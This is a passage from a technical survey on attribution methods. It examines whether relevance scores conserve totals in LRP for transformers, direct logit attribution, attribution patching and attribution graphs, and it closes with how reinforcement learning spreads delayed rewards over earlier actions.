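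Ali and colleagues also tested the order of the scores. They started with an empty input, added the highest-scoring parts first and recorded the model's probability for the correct class. Higher averages are better:

| Treated as constant | Film reviews | Hate-speech tweets | Molecules | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gradient times input) | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
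| LayerNorm divisor | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

The full remedy improved on gradient times input for all nine datasets in the paper, and most of the gain came from correcting LayerNorm, where the loss of relevance was most severe. Here the wrong total was a sign of a real fault. But a ranking can be good even when the total is badly wrong. On the digits, correcting a sum that was almost anticorrelated with the output raised the test score by only 0.006.

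#### Sharing credit with the attention weights

Treating the attention weights as constants gives them no credit, so a token gets none for directing the model's attention elsewhere. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) instead splits the relevance equally between the weights and the contents.

Splitting relevance equally between the two factors of each multiplication conserves the total, but the shares then depend on how the software groups its multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the factor 4 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the factor 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The shares sum to 24 in both cases, but they differ even though both networks compute the same function. AttnLRP therefore violates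 implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind integrated gradients.

You et al. confirmed this with two small attention networks that shared the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out each gave the two networks identical scores.

AttnLRP must also pass relevance through the *softmax*, the function that turns matching scores into weights that sum to 1. Its rule here is gradient times input, which does not conserve the total. If every matching score is 0, each of n tokens still has a weight of 1/n, but the rule passes back no relevance. Arras and colleagues defend this loss by comparing the softmax to a bias, because the softmax produces a non-zero output even when its inputs are zero.

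### Relevance that belongs to positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need a separate signal for each token's position. Some models add a position vector P to the token's own vector E before the first layer. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods reported only the relevance of E.

Their first lemma follows from the fact that the relevance arriving at P + E is the relevance of P plus the relevance of E. A map that omits P therefore has the wrong total whenever the relevance of P does not sum to zero. In three sizes of DeiT, an image classifier, positions accounted for 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% of the total relevance.

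Newer language models often use *rotary* encodings, which rotate vectors inside every attention layer by an angle that depends on position. For these models, Bakish and colleagues create a separate entry for position in each layer. Their second lemma states that the new rules conserve the total, but the proof assumes that the old rules already did. The lemma therefore shows only that the new entries add no further leak, and AttnLRP's leak in the softmax remains. If the old rules did conserve the total, checking the sum would not have revealed that they left out position, because software that treats a rotation as a constant gives position's share to the tokens.

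The third lemma gives a case where existing rules fail completely, a two-token model whose output depends only on position. All the weights that multiply the tokens' contents are zero, so the output comes from the position signal and a bias. The existing rules give both tokens a score of zero, although the output is not zero.

Bakish and colleagues tested the new rules on a Llama 2 model they had trained to classify film reviews. Adding the highest-scoring tokens first gave 0.796 for the new rules, 0.779 for AttnLRP and 0.771 for position scores alone. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3, position scores alone did better than AttnLRP (0.374 against 0.365). Positions evidently carry information that the older maps left out.

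It is less clear that restoring the total caused the improvement. Each token's final score adds up only the positive parts, so the scores a user sees no longer sum to the output. Bakish and colleagues use separate entries for each layer to stop negative relevance from cancelling positive relevance. When they removed these entries, the result for Llama 2 fell to 0.759, and that version was worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures.

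### Repairing the total by rescaling

Researchers can also correct the sum without finding out why it was wrong. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) start with a rule that gives each factor of a matrix product the full relevance. They prove that this doubles the total, then rescale the two factors' scores to restore it. Both factors had the same total, so the correction halves every score and leaves the order of the scores at that step unchanged.

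The same rescaling applies to *skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. Chefer and colleagues show that relevance can explode here even though the total is conserved, just as it did in the neuron with shares of 20 and −19. Their formula gives each branch a new total of

relevance × |old total of this branch| / (sum of both branches' absolute totals).

Suppose the branches have totals of 20 and −19 and should sum to 1. Rescaling gives them 20/39 and 19/39, or about 0.51 and 0.49. These totals are much smaller and sum to 1, but the branch that lowered the output now has a positive total almost as large as the other's. Arras and colleagues call this kind of conservation artificial and leave the method out of their comparison.

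When Chefer and colleagues compared the complete method's maps with outlines of the pictured objects, the maps classified 79.7% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 51.1% for standard LRP and 76.3% for a version that stopped at the last attention layer. But the method also multiplies relevance by gradients and discards negative values, and they credit most of the advantage to combining relevance with gradients. None of their tests removes only the rescaling, so the results don't show whether the rescaling helped.

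### Maps that ignore the later layers

In 2018 Adebayo and others proposed a simple test for explanations. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and checked whether the explanation changed. The last layers determine which class the network chooses, so an explanation that stays the same cannot account for that choice.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf write in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that the 2018 paper reported a failure only for Guided Backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients. They ran the test on more methods, using 200 ImageNet photographs, and found that several LRP rules failed too. With α = 1 and β = 0, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one photograph were almost indistinguishable.

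With α = 1 and β = 0, every share is zero or positive, so passing relevance through a layer multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the class being explained can change only the overall scale of the map.

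A two-neuron example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, the split is 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 to 0.48 after two, and 0.5002 to 0.4998 after five. Starting from the second neuron gives the same numbers in reverse. The total is always 1, but after five layers it is almost impossible to tell where the relevance started.

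Sixt and colleagues measured this loss by inserting random relevance vectors at the last layer and comparing the results at the first. For most of the methods they tested, the results pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 had the same problem. Much larger values avoided it but produced noisy maps.

Basic LRP and DeepLIFT both passed. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it failed when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction. Conservation doesn't explain which methods passed, because basic LRP and the α = 1, β = 0 rule both conserve relevance apart from biases, yet only basic LRP passed. Guided Backpropagation, which doesn't conserve relevance, also failed.

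#### Replies from defenders

Supporters of LRP had already proposed changes to make the maps depend more on the class. One used the basic rule in the final layers and an alpha-beta rule in the earlier ones. On VGG-16, an older image network, this made the maps respond to randomization. Sixt and colleagues found that the later layers could then make whole regions brighter or dimmer but could not change which details stood out within them. On ResNet-50, a deeper network, the maps still converged. Another proposal subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one. This brings out small differences, but the maps it subtracts still have the same fault.

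*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the test itself, and there are good reasons not to use it to rank methods. Randomizing the last layer leaves all the earlier layers intact, so a correct map might keep much of its structure. A method that produced pure noise would also pass easily. These objections don't explain the cat and spaniel result, though, because that comparison used a trained network with no randomized weights.

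*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends the maps differently, arguing that they show which input information the network used rather than scores for the inputs. This reading could explain why the maps trace the outlines of objects so well. But it gives up the main attraction of conservation, because information used in a decision isn't an amount of the output that can be added up.

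Sixt and colleagues concede that the fault may matter little in some applications. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, for example, local details predict the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence. The fault also affects some rules much more than others. LRP for language models generally uses the epsilon rule, which is close to the basic rule that passed.

### Recent comparisons on language models

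Arras and colleagues compared conserving and non-conserving methods on a task with a known answer. A language model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and a good explanation should point to the verb's subject. They used about 29,000 natural sentences, kept only those the model got right, and counted how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. "LRP" here means the version that treats attention weights as constants. ALTI-Logit is another method whose terms sum to the output, but it assigns some of that total to internal layers instead of tokens.

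| Method | Conserves the total, apart from biases | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | yes | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | yes, with internal terms | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | no (softmax) | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Size of the gradient | no | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | no | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | – | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

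Methods that try to divide up the output did much better than plain gradients on GPT-2 and Llama. Among those methods, stricter conservation was not generally an advantage. AttnLRP loses relevance in the softmax, yet it did better than LRP on BERT and Llama, though worse on GPT-2. The two methods ranked the same way on the larger models in each family. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the families differ.

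A study by You and colleagues used a different standard, agreement with leave-one-out scores. On short movie reviews, the version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients, which is complete, had correlations of −0.05 on the short reviews and 0.00 on the longer ones.

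They also removed tokens in order of relevance, starting from either end of the ranking, and measured how well each method separated important tokens from unimportant ones. AttnLRP scored slightly better than the other version of LRP on the short reviews (0.83 against 0.79) and worse on the long ones (6.36 against 6.75). Leave-one-out scored 0.78 and 3.14, below both versions of LRP. Because leave-one-out has the OR problem, a method that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

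## Splitting a language model's output among its internal parts

Researchers who study how language models compute their answers often want to divide a prediction among a model's internal parts instead of its input tokens. The parts might be attention heads, single neurons or *MLP layers*, which process each token's vector separately.

A transformer seems made for this kind of accounting. Every attention layer and MLP layer adds its output to a running sum called the *residual stream*. At the end, the model divides the sum by a measure of its size and computes a score, or *logit*, for each possible next token. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, show that the logit is then a sum of one term per component, as long as the divisor stays fixed:

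logit of token t = Σ (wₜ · c) / σ, summed over all components c.

Here c is a component's output vector, wₜ is the vector of output weights for token t, and σ is the root mean square of the final sum. The input token's starting vector, its *embedding*, is also a component. Each term is its component's *direct logit attribution*.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the token's weights are (1, 2):

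| Component | Output c | wₜ · c | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.8 |
| Attention layer | (3, 2) | 7 | 1.4 |
| MLP layer | (−4, 4) | 4 | 0.8 |
| Total | (1, 7) | 15 | 3.0 |

The root mean square of (1, 7) is 5, so each share is the dot product divided by 5. The shares add up exactly, without averaging over orders or paths. An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, and an MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so an analyst can divide the shares further.

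These terms cover only what a component adds to the logit directly. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had almost no direct effect, although replacing their outputs changed the prediction a lot. Early layers mostly supply information that later layers use, so direct logit attribution credits the later layers.

### Contributions that later layers cancel

An exact sum can also contain large terms that cancel. If one head adds 5 to a logit and a later head responds by subtracting 4.5, the scores correctly sum to 0.5. But someone who looks only at the highest-scoring heads will think the first head was a major reason for the prediction.

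Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that six of the eight heads in the third layer of a four-layer language model together removed about 91% of what one head in the first layer had added to the residual stream. To check that the later heads were responding to the first one, the researchers subtracted its output from the information those heads could copy. With that change, 91% of the first head's output remained after the third attention layer, compared with 12% in a normal run.

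The researchers then looked for prompts on which direct logit attribution would mislead. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". The first-layer head got substantial credit for favouring "bottom" over "top". Yet its credit hardly changed when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so the credit didn't come from the content of the prompt. The same replacement greatly changed the scores of the other high-scoring heads.

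This study covered one head in a small model, but cancellation also occurs in larger ones. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to partly reverse the one before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4, where 0 would mean the outputs had unrelated directions. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

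Patrawala and colleagues did not measure direct logit attribution, but their result suggests that scoring neighbouring layers separately will often overstate how much of their contributions remains at the output. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, an older model that researchers often use to test attribution methods, so a method that works on GPT-2 might do worse on newer models.

### What happens when a component is removed

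One way to check a component's direct score is to remove the component and measure how far the logit falls. McGrath and colleagues did this for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts, which avoids giving later layers an unnatural vector of zeros.

McGrath and colleagues expected removing a layer to do at least as much damage as its direct score implied, because removal could also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it did less. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. They call the first response the *hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads. The general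 name for this kind of compensation is *self-repair*.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) shows how cancellation alone can produce this gap. Suppose component P adds 1 to a logit and a later component N responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Without P, N has nothing to respond to, so removing P lowers the logit by only 0.3. Removing only N raises it by 0.7. The removal effects therefore give credits of 0.3 and −0.7, which sum to −0.4, while the direct scores of 1 and −0.7 sum to the correct 0.3.

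Even the final normalization can partly offset the removal of a component. In the example with two-number vectors, the attention layer's share was 1.4. Removing its output changes the final sum from (1, 7) to (−2, 5), and the divisor falls from 5 to about 3.81. The logit falls from 3 to 8/3.81, or about 2.1. This is a drop of 0.9 instead of 1.4, even though no other component changed its output.

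Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models, typically using a million tokens of ordinary training text. On the tokens where each head had the largest direct effect, normalization alone made up for roughly 30% of that effect on average, a figure they consider only a rough guide. A few neurons often accounted for much of the remaining repair, but these neurons varied between prompts. The amount of repair also varied widely, and sometimes the prediction improved after a removal.

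The direct score measures what a head contributed in the actual run, while the removal effect measures how much the output changes without that head. If a backup head takes over whenever the main head is missing, removal gives the main head no credit, as in the OR case. Direct logit attribution gives the main head all the credit, while a Shapley split would give half to the backup, even though the backup contributed nothing in the actual run.

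Rushing and Nanda think incomplete repair is often tolerable when finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out. But a borderline component could be wrongly left out.

### Estimating removal effects with gradients

Replacing a component's activation with its value on another prompt is called *activation patching*. It requires a separate run for each part, and GPT-2 small, one of the smallest models in common use, has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP layers. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once with a gradient:

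estimated effect = (c′ − c) · ∂L/∂c,

where c is the activation on the original prompt, c′ is the activation on the altered one, and L is the quantity being explained, such as the difference between two logits. This takes two forward runs and one backward run, however many parts there are.

Neither the scores nor the true patching effects have a fixed total. If three components form a chain and each passes on the whole signal, patching any one removes the whole effect, so the three patching effects sum to three times its size. A complete division is possible only among parts that don't feed into one another.

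The estimate can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimate explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of patching connections, and typically made those effects look about twice as large as they were. *AtP* (2024) identified two ways the method misses important components. Attention can be saturated, so that a small change in the matching scores does almost nothing although a large one would matter. A component's effects along different routes can also cancel in the gradient.

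One remedy is to measure the curvature that a straight-line estimate ignores. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) measures it only for components flagged as unreliable. Across three models, correcting 7% to 19% of the components reduced the median error by 10% to 30%.

#### Averaging gradients along a path

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used the path from integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. It moves the input embeddings in steps from the altered prompt to the original and averages the gradients for each connection. They tested it on GPT-2 small by keeping only the highest-scoring connections and replacing the activations on the others with their values on the altered prompt. The connections kept form a circuit, which is *faithful* if the model still performs as before.

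EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than plain attribution patching on four of six tasks. The plain method's circuits failed completely at matching verbs to their subjects until they had 1,000 connections. When the task was naming a word's category, the plain method's circuit with 2,000 connections recovered about half of the model's performance, while a version of EAP-IG recovered all of it. On the other two tasks, identifying the recipient in a sentence and reproducing gender stereotypes, the two methods performed similarly, and circuits based on true patching effects were sometimes better than both.

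Completeness is unlikely to explain the gain, because EAP-IG's scores for internal parts need not sum to the change in the output. Suppose an input x goes from 0 to 1, a single hidden unit computes h = x², and the output is h². The output rises by 1, all of it through h. The gradient of the output with respect to h is 2h, or 2x², which averages ⅔ along the path. Since h changes by 1, the method gives it a credit of ⅔. Moving h in a straight line would give the correct credit of 1. Hanna and colleagues compared their method with a slower variant that interpolates the internal activations in this way, and the two methods found about equally faithful circuits.

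EAP-IG found good circuits with three to five steps, whereas getting attributions that sum accurately to the total usually takes at least 20. Averaging just the gradients at the two ends of the path did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement. This suggests that flat gradients are the main problem, since a second gradient can reveal a component that the first one misses. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also describes EAP-IG as a remedy for flat gradients. But the evidence is indirect, because Hanna and colleagues did not test completeness separately.

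#### Replacing gradients with relevance rules

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. It uses the LRP rules that hold attention weights and normalization divisors constant and split products equally. On 100 prompts about the recipient in a sentence, RelP's estimates for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the true patching effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

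Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested RelP on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost all settings, with one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's verb agreement almost perfectly. The choice of method mattered less in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of Pythia-1B in which RelP and integrated gradients agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons.

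RelP's success is weak evidence for completeness, because its scores need not sum to the change in output. Its rules are designed to conserve the total when the coefficients multiply the activations themselves, but RelP usually multiplies them by the difference in activations between two prompts. Suppose a product has two factors, both equal to 2. The equal split gives each a coefficient of 1, and the credits of 2 and 2 sum to the output of 4. If both factors fall to 1 on the altered prompt, the scores of −1 and −1 sum to −2, but the output falls by 3.

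RelP's high correlation therefore came from scores that didn't have to add up to the total change. Its rules for conserving relevance may help because they also remove misleading gradients, such as the near-zero gradients that normalization can cause. Neither RelP study separates this effect from that of conservation itself.

### Attribution graphs and their error terms

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, describes a method that keeps an exact sum but gives the unexplained part its own entry. The method starts by training a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers. This network is built from *features*, units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognizable concept. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

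Even with the largest set of features for an 18-layer model, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an *error node* equal to the difference wherever the substitute differs from the original. They also hold the attention weights and normalization divisors at their original values. With both changes, the substitute reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly.

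The resulting *attribution graph* connects tokens, features, error nodes and output logits. The input to feature t, before its activation function, is the sum of its incoming connections:

hₜ = Σ aₛ · wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of source s and wₛₜ is the weight from s to t. In one example, the model completes the acronym of an invented organization, the National Digital Analytics Group, with "DAG". The graph shows paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to a feature that promotes "DAG".

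#### Measuring what the graph leaves out

The error nodes are a remainder term that makes the sums exact however poor the imitation is. If the substitute's features contributed nothing, the errors would supply all the MLP outputs and the sums would still be exact. Ameisen and colleagues therefore report two scores for how much of the graph depends on errors. The *completeness score* measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. The *replacement score* measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. A graph can have a low completeness score even though its sums are complete in this report's sense.

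If errors supply 20% of the input to every node, the completeness score is 0.8. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the tokens. If each path from the tokens to the output passes through one feature, errors enter at two points, so this score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and it is lower for longer paths. For one prompt, a graph built from Anthropic's cross-layer features had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With single-layer features, which tend to produce longer paths, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

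Both scores use the absolute sizes of the connections. Contributions of 5 and −4.5 therefore count as 9.5 units of influence, even though they add only 0.5 to the result. The scores measure how much influence comes from errors, but not how much of the rest cancels.

When Ameisen and colleagues delete parts of a graph to make it readable, they also count those parts as errors, so a reader can see how much of the explanation was lost to simplification. For another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, one with 55 nodes had 0.70, and one with 27 nodes had 0.58.

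#### Whether a visible remainder is more informative

Suppose a feature's input is 4. Two known sources supply 2 and 1.2, and an error node supplies the remaining 0.8. An analyst could delete the error and scale the other two up to 2.5 and 1.5. The total would still be 4, but the reader would no longer know that a fifth of it was unexplained. The scaling also assumes, without evidence, that the unexplained part came from the same two sources in the same proportions.

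What the learned features miss can be important. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the error terms from Pythia-70M, using a related set of learned features. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance, while removing those for the attention and MLP layers did less harm. An error node shows where something is missing, but it has no incoming connections, so a reader cannot trace what produced it.

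A small remainder doesn't prove that an explanation is right either, because the substitute could produce the same numbers by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing activations in both the substitute and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. For pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. The graphs are therefore useful for generating hypotheses that researchers still need to test on the original model.

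Later projects use the graphs to detect mistakes. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trains a classifier to recognize incorrect reasoning steps from the structure of their graphs, and finds that the signs of error differ between kinds of task. *CodeCircuit* (2026) applies the idea to model-written code. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs for other models and includes the error nodes.

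Arora and colleagues avoid reconstruction errors by using the model's own neurons as the parts. They argue that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of learned features. But Ameisen and colleagues found neurons harder to interpret than their learned features, so avoiding the error term this way may make the explanation harder to understand.

Both approaches treat the attention weights as constants, so neither has an entry for them. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the model attends. If so, that contribution is missing from both the features and the errors, even though every sum in the graph is exact.

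## Spreading a delayed reward over earlier actions

In reinforcement learning, credits can serve as the rewards an agent trains on, which gives a reason to fix their total that doesn't apply to explanations. If an agent's only reward comes at the end of an episode, a designer can spread the same total over the episode in smaller amounts without changing which policy is best.

The proof is short. Call the sequence of states and actions in an episode a trajectory, τ, and its return G(τ). The expected return of a policy π is

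J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · G(τ), summed over all trajectories.

The probability P(τ | π) depends on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards. If the new rewards add up to G(τ) on every trajectory, every term in the sum stays the same, so each policy keeps its expected return and the best policy does not change. *RUDDER* states this as a theorem.

The argument requires that rewards are not discounted, because a discounted reward is worth more if it arrives earlier. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. One route gives a reward of 1 at the third step, which is worth 0.81, and another gives 0.85 at the first step, so the second route is better. Spreading the first route's reward evenly over its three steps raises its value to about 0.90, and the agent now prefers the worse route.

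### What the total leaves open

The theorem allows any split. For an episode of four steps with a return of 1, the designer could give a reward of ¼ at each step, the whole reward at the first step, or 100 at the first step and −99 at the second. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier methods, including one that uses the even split.

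Some of these splits are useless in practice. A learning algorithm usually evaluates an action by the rewards that follow it. If the whole return arrives at the first step, no reward follows the later actions, so the algorithm learns nothing about them. With the even split, only a quarter of the return follows the last of four actions. This problem disappears if each reward depends only on what has happened so far, because the rewards given before an action then cannot depend on it.

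Lin and colleagues relax the requirement that the rewards for individual steps sum to the return. They cut each trajectory in two at a random point and train a network to score the parts so that their scores sum to the return. A step's reward is the increase in the first part's score when that step is added, averaged over the histories that could have led to the same state. Because of the averaging, the rewards sum to the return only in expectation. Lin and colleagues show that, apart from approximation error, using these rewards shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

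### Potential-based shaping

An older technique, *potential-based shaping*, keeps the original reward and adds extra rewards to it. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be a guess at how close the agent is to success. Moving from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the extra rewards over an episode add up to the last potential minus the first, because all the others cancel. If the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions cannot affect this total, so the best policy stays the same.

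Suppose the potentials in a successful three-step episode are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and finally 0. The extra rewards are 0.3, 0.4 and −0.9. In a failed episode with potentials 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, they are 0.3, −0.4 and −0.1. Both sets sum to −0.2, so with a final reward of 1 for success, the successful episode's total is still exactly 1 higher. This difference stays the same even if the potentials are badly wrong. The intermediate potentials also cancel with discounting, so shaping avoids the problem with the two routes.

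*RUDDER* argues that shaping leaves the delayed reward in place, so learning can still be very slow. In the successful episode, however, the last step gives only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the potential has already supplied most of the reward. If the potential equalled the true expected return in every state, the agent's remaining reward would average zero. But the designer rarely knows the expected return in advance.

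### Paying out changes in a prediction

*RUDDER* (2018) divides the return among an episode's steps using a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and can store information as it goes. The network is trained on completed episodes to predict the final return after every step, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction.

Suppose the predictions after four steps are 0.2, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the actual return is 1. The step rewards are 0.2, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.2, which sum to 0.9. A final correction of 0.1, the remaining prediction error, brings the total to 1. Like the error nodes in an attribution graph, this correction keeps the sum exact even if the network predicts poorly. A network that always predicted 0 would leave the agent with its original delayed reward.

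Good predictions make learning much easier. If they are exact, the average future reward after any step is zero. An action's average immediate reward then equals its original Q-value, apart from an amount that depends only on the state. The agent can therefore compare actions by averaging immediate rewards, without waiting for each episode to end.

The *RUDDER* paper also considers dividing the predicted return with integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation. Both would preserve the total, apart from their usual errors, but they use information from later in the episode to credit an earlier step, so that step's reward can depend on later actions. Changes in the prediction avoid this problem because they use only what has happened so far.

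A network can also predict the return well without identifying the actions that caused it. If the last state contains a running score, for example, the network can read that score and ignore everything earlier. RUDDER therefore gives the network mainly the differences between successive steps. On Atari games, the network receives the pixels that changed from one frame to the next, together with the current frame.

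On three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than every alternative tested. In one task, where only the first two of 20 moves mattered, it also beat several forms of reward shaping. Results were more mixed on 52 Atari games, where RUDDER learned faster than PPO, a standard algorithm, on 32 and slower on 20. Its final scores were higher on 29 and lower on 23. The paper reports RUDDER's clearest gains on games with long delays, and warns that prediction errors can create misleading rewards.

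### Separating skill from luck

A return also depends on chance, and a short derivation shows how much. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under the current policy, with no discounting. An action's advantage is A = Q − V. Its *luck term*, B, is the amount by which the next reward and state turn out better than expected:

Bₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ).

Adding the advantage to the luck term removes Q:

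Aₜ + Bₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

When these are summed over an episode, the intermediate values cancel and the final value is zero. That leaves

G − V(s₀) = ΣAₜ + ΣBₜ.

The return minus its starting value is therefore the sum of the advantages plus the sum of the luck terms. The right-hand side of the previous equation is also the reward that shaping would give with V as the potential. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) credit this decomposition to Pan and Schölkopf in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*.

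Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between skill and luck with a small game. The first action chooses a branch. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin flip determines the reward and the last action has no effect. The policy chooses every action at random, so the expected return is ½ both at the start and on either branch.

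On a lucky win, every advantage is zero, because the first action chose between two branches that were each worth ½ and the last action had no effect. The return is still ½ above the value at the start, and the luck term for the coin accounts for the whole difference. On a skilled win, the last action has an advantage of ½ and the luck terms are zero.

### Shapley credit from replayed episodes

Li and colleagues think the first action deserves more credit when it leads to the skill branch, because it gives the last action a chance to matter. They treat the actions as players in a coalition game and calculate Shapley values by replaying the episode.

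A replay replaces some of the actions with fresh choices from a baseline policy. The remaining actions stay the same as long as the replay is in the same state as the original episode. Chance events stay the same while the state and action both match, and the simulator draws new ones when they don't. The value of a set of actions is how much the return falls on average when fresh choices replace that set. The credits therefore sum to the actual return minus the average return of replays in which every action is new.

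Suppose the baseline is the agent's own random policy, the coin's result is hidden until the end, and the coin lands the same way in every replay that enters the luck branch. After a win in the luck branch, replacing the first action sends half the replays to the luck branch, where they all win, and half to the skill branch, where they win half the time. The average return is ¾, so the first action gets a credit of ¼. Replacing the last action changes nothing, so it gets 0.

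On a skilled win, replacing only the first action lowers the reward by ¼, replacing only the last lowers it by ½, and replacing both lowers it by ½. Averaging over the two orders of replacement gives the first action a credit of ⅛ and the last action a credit of ⅜.

| Rule | Lucky win: first and last action | Lucky win: separate entry | Skilled win: first and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split of the return | ½ and ½ | none | ½ and ½ |
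| RUDDER with perfect predictions | ½ and 0 | ½ (correction) | ½ and ½ |
| Advantages | 0 and 0 | ½ (luck) | 0 and ½ |
| Counterfactual Shapley credit | ¼ and 0 | none | ⅛ and ⅜ |

Li and colleagues present the game as evidence that their method gives the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. But when both episodes end in a win, the first action gets ⅛ on the skill branch and ¼ on the luck branch. Their claim does hold if we average the luck branch's credit over both results of the coin, because a loss there gives the first action −¼ and the average is 0.

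#### Where the luck goes

If the total must equal the return and there is no separate entry for chance, some action must get credit for luck. Under the even split, the irrelevant last action gets ½ of the credit for a lucky win. RUDDER's correction would absorb the luck in this game, but only because the coin's result is hidden until the end. If the agent could see the result before its last action, the prediction would rise from ½ to 1 at that step, and the last action would get that ½ of credit.

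Counterfactual Shapley credit divides a different total. Half the replays of a lucky win keep the winning coin, so part of the luck appears in both returns and cancels. The remaining ¼ goes to the first action, because taking a different branch would have lost the benefit of that coin.

An agent can still learn the right behavior when its actions get credit for luck. Over many episodes, every option for the last action on the luck branch earns the same average reward, so the errors average out. But the agent needs more episodes to learn this, especially if chance affects the reward much more than its actions do.

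#### What the new total preserves

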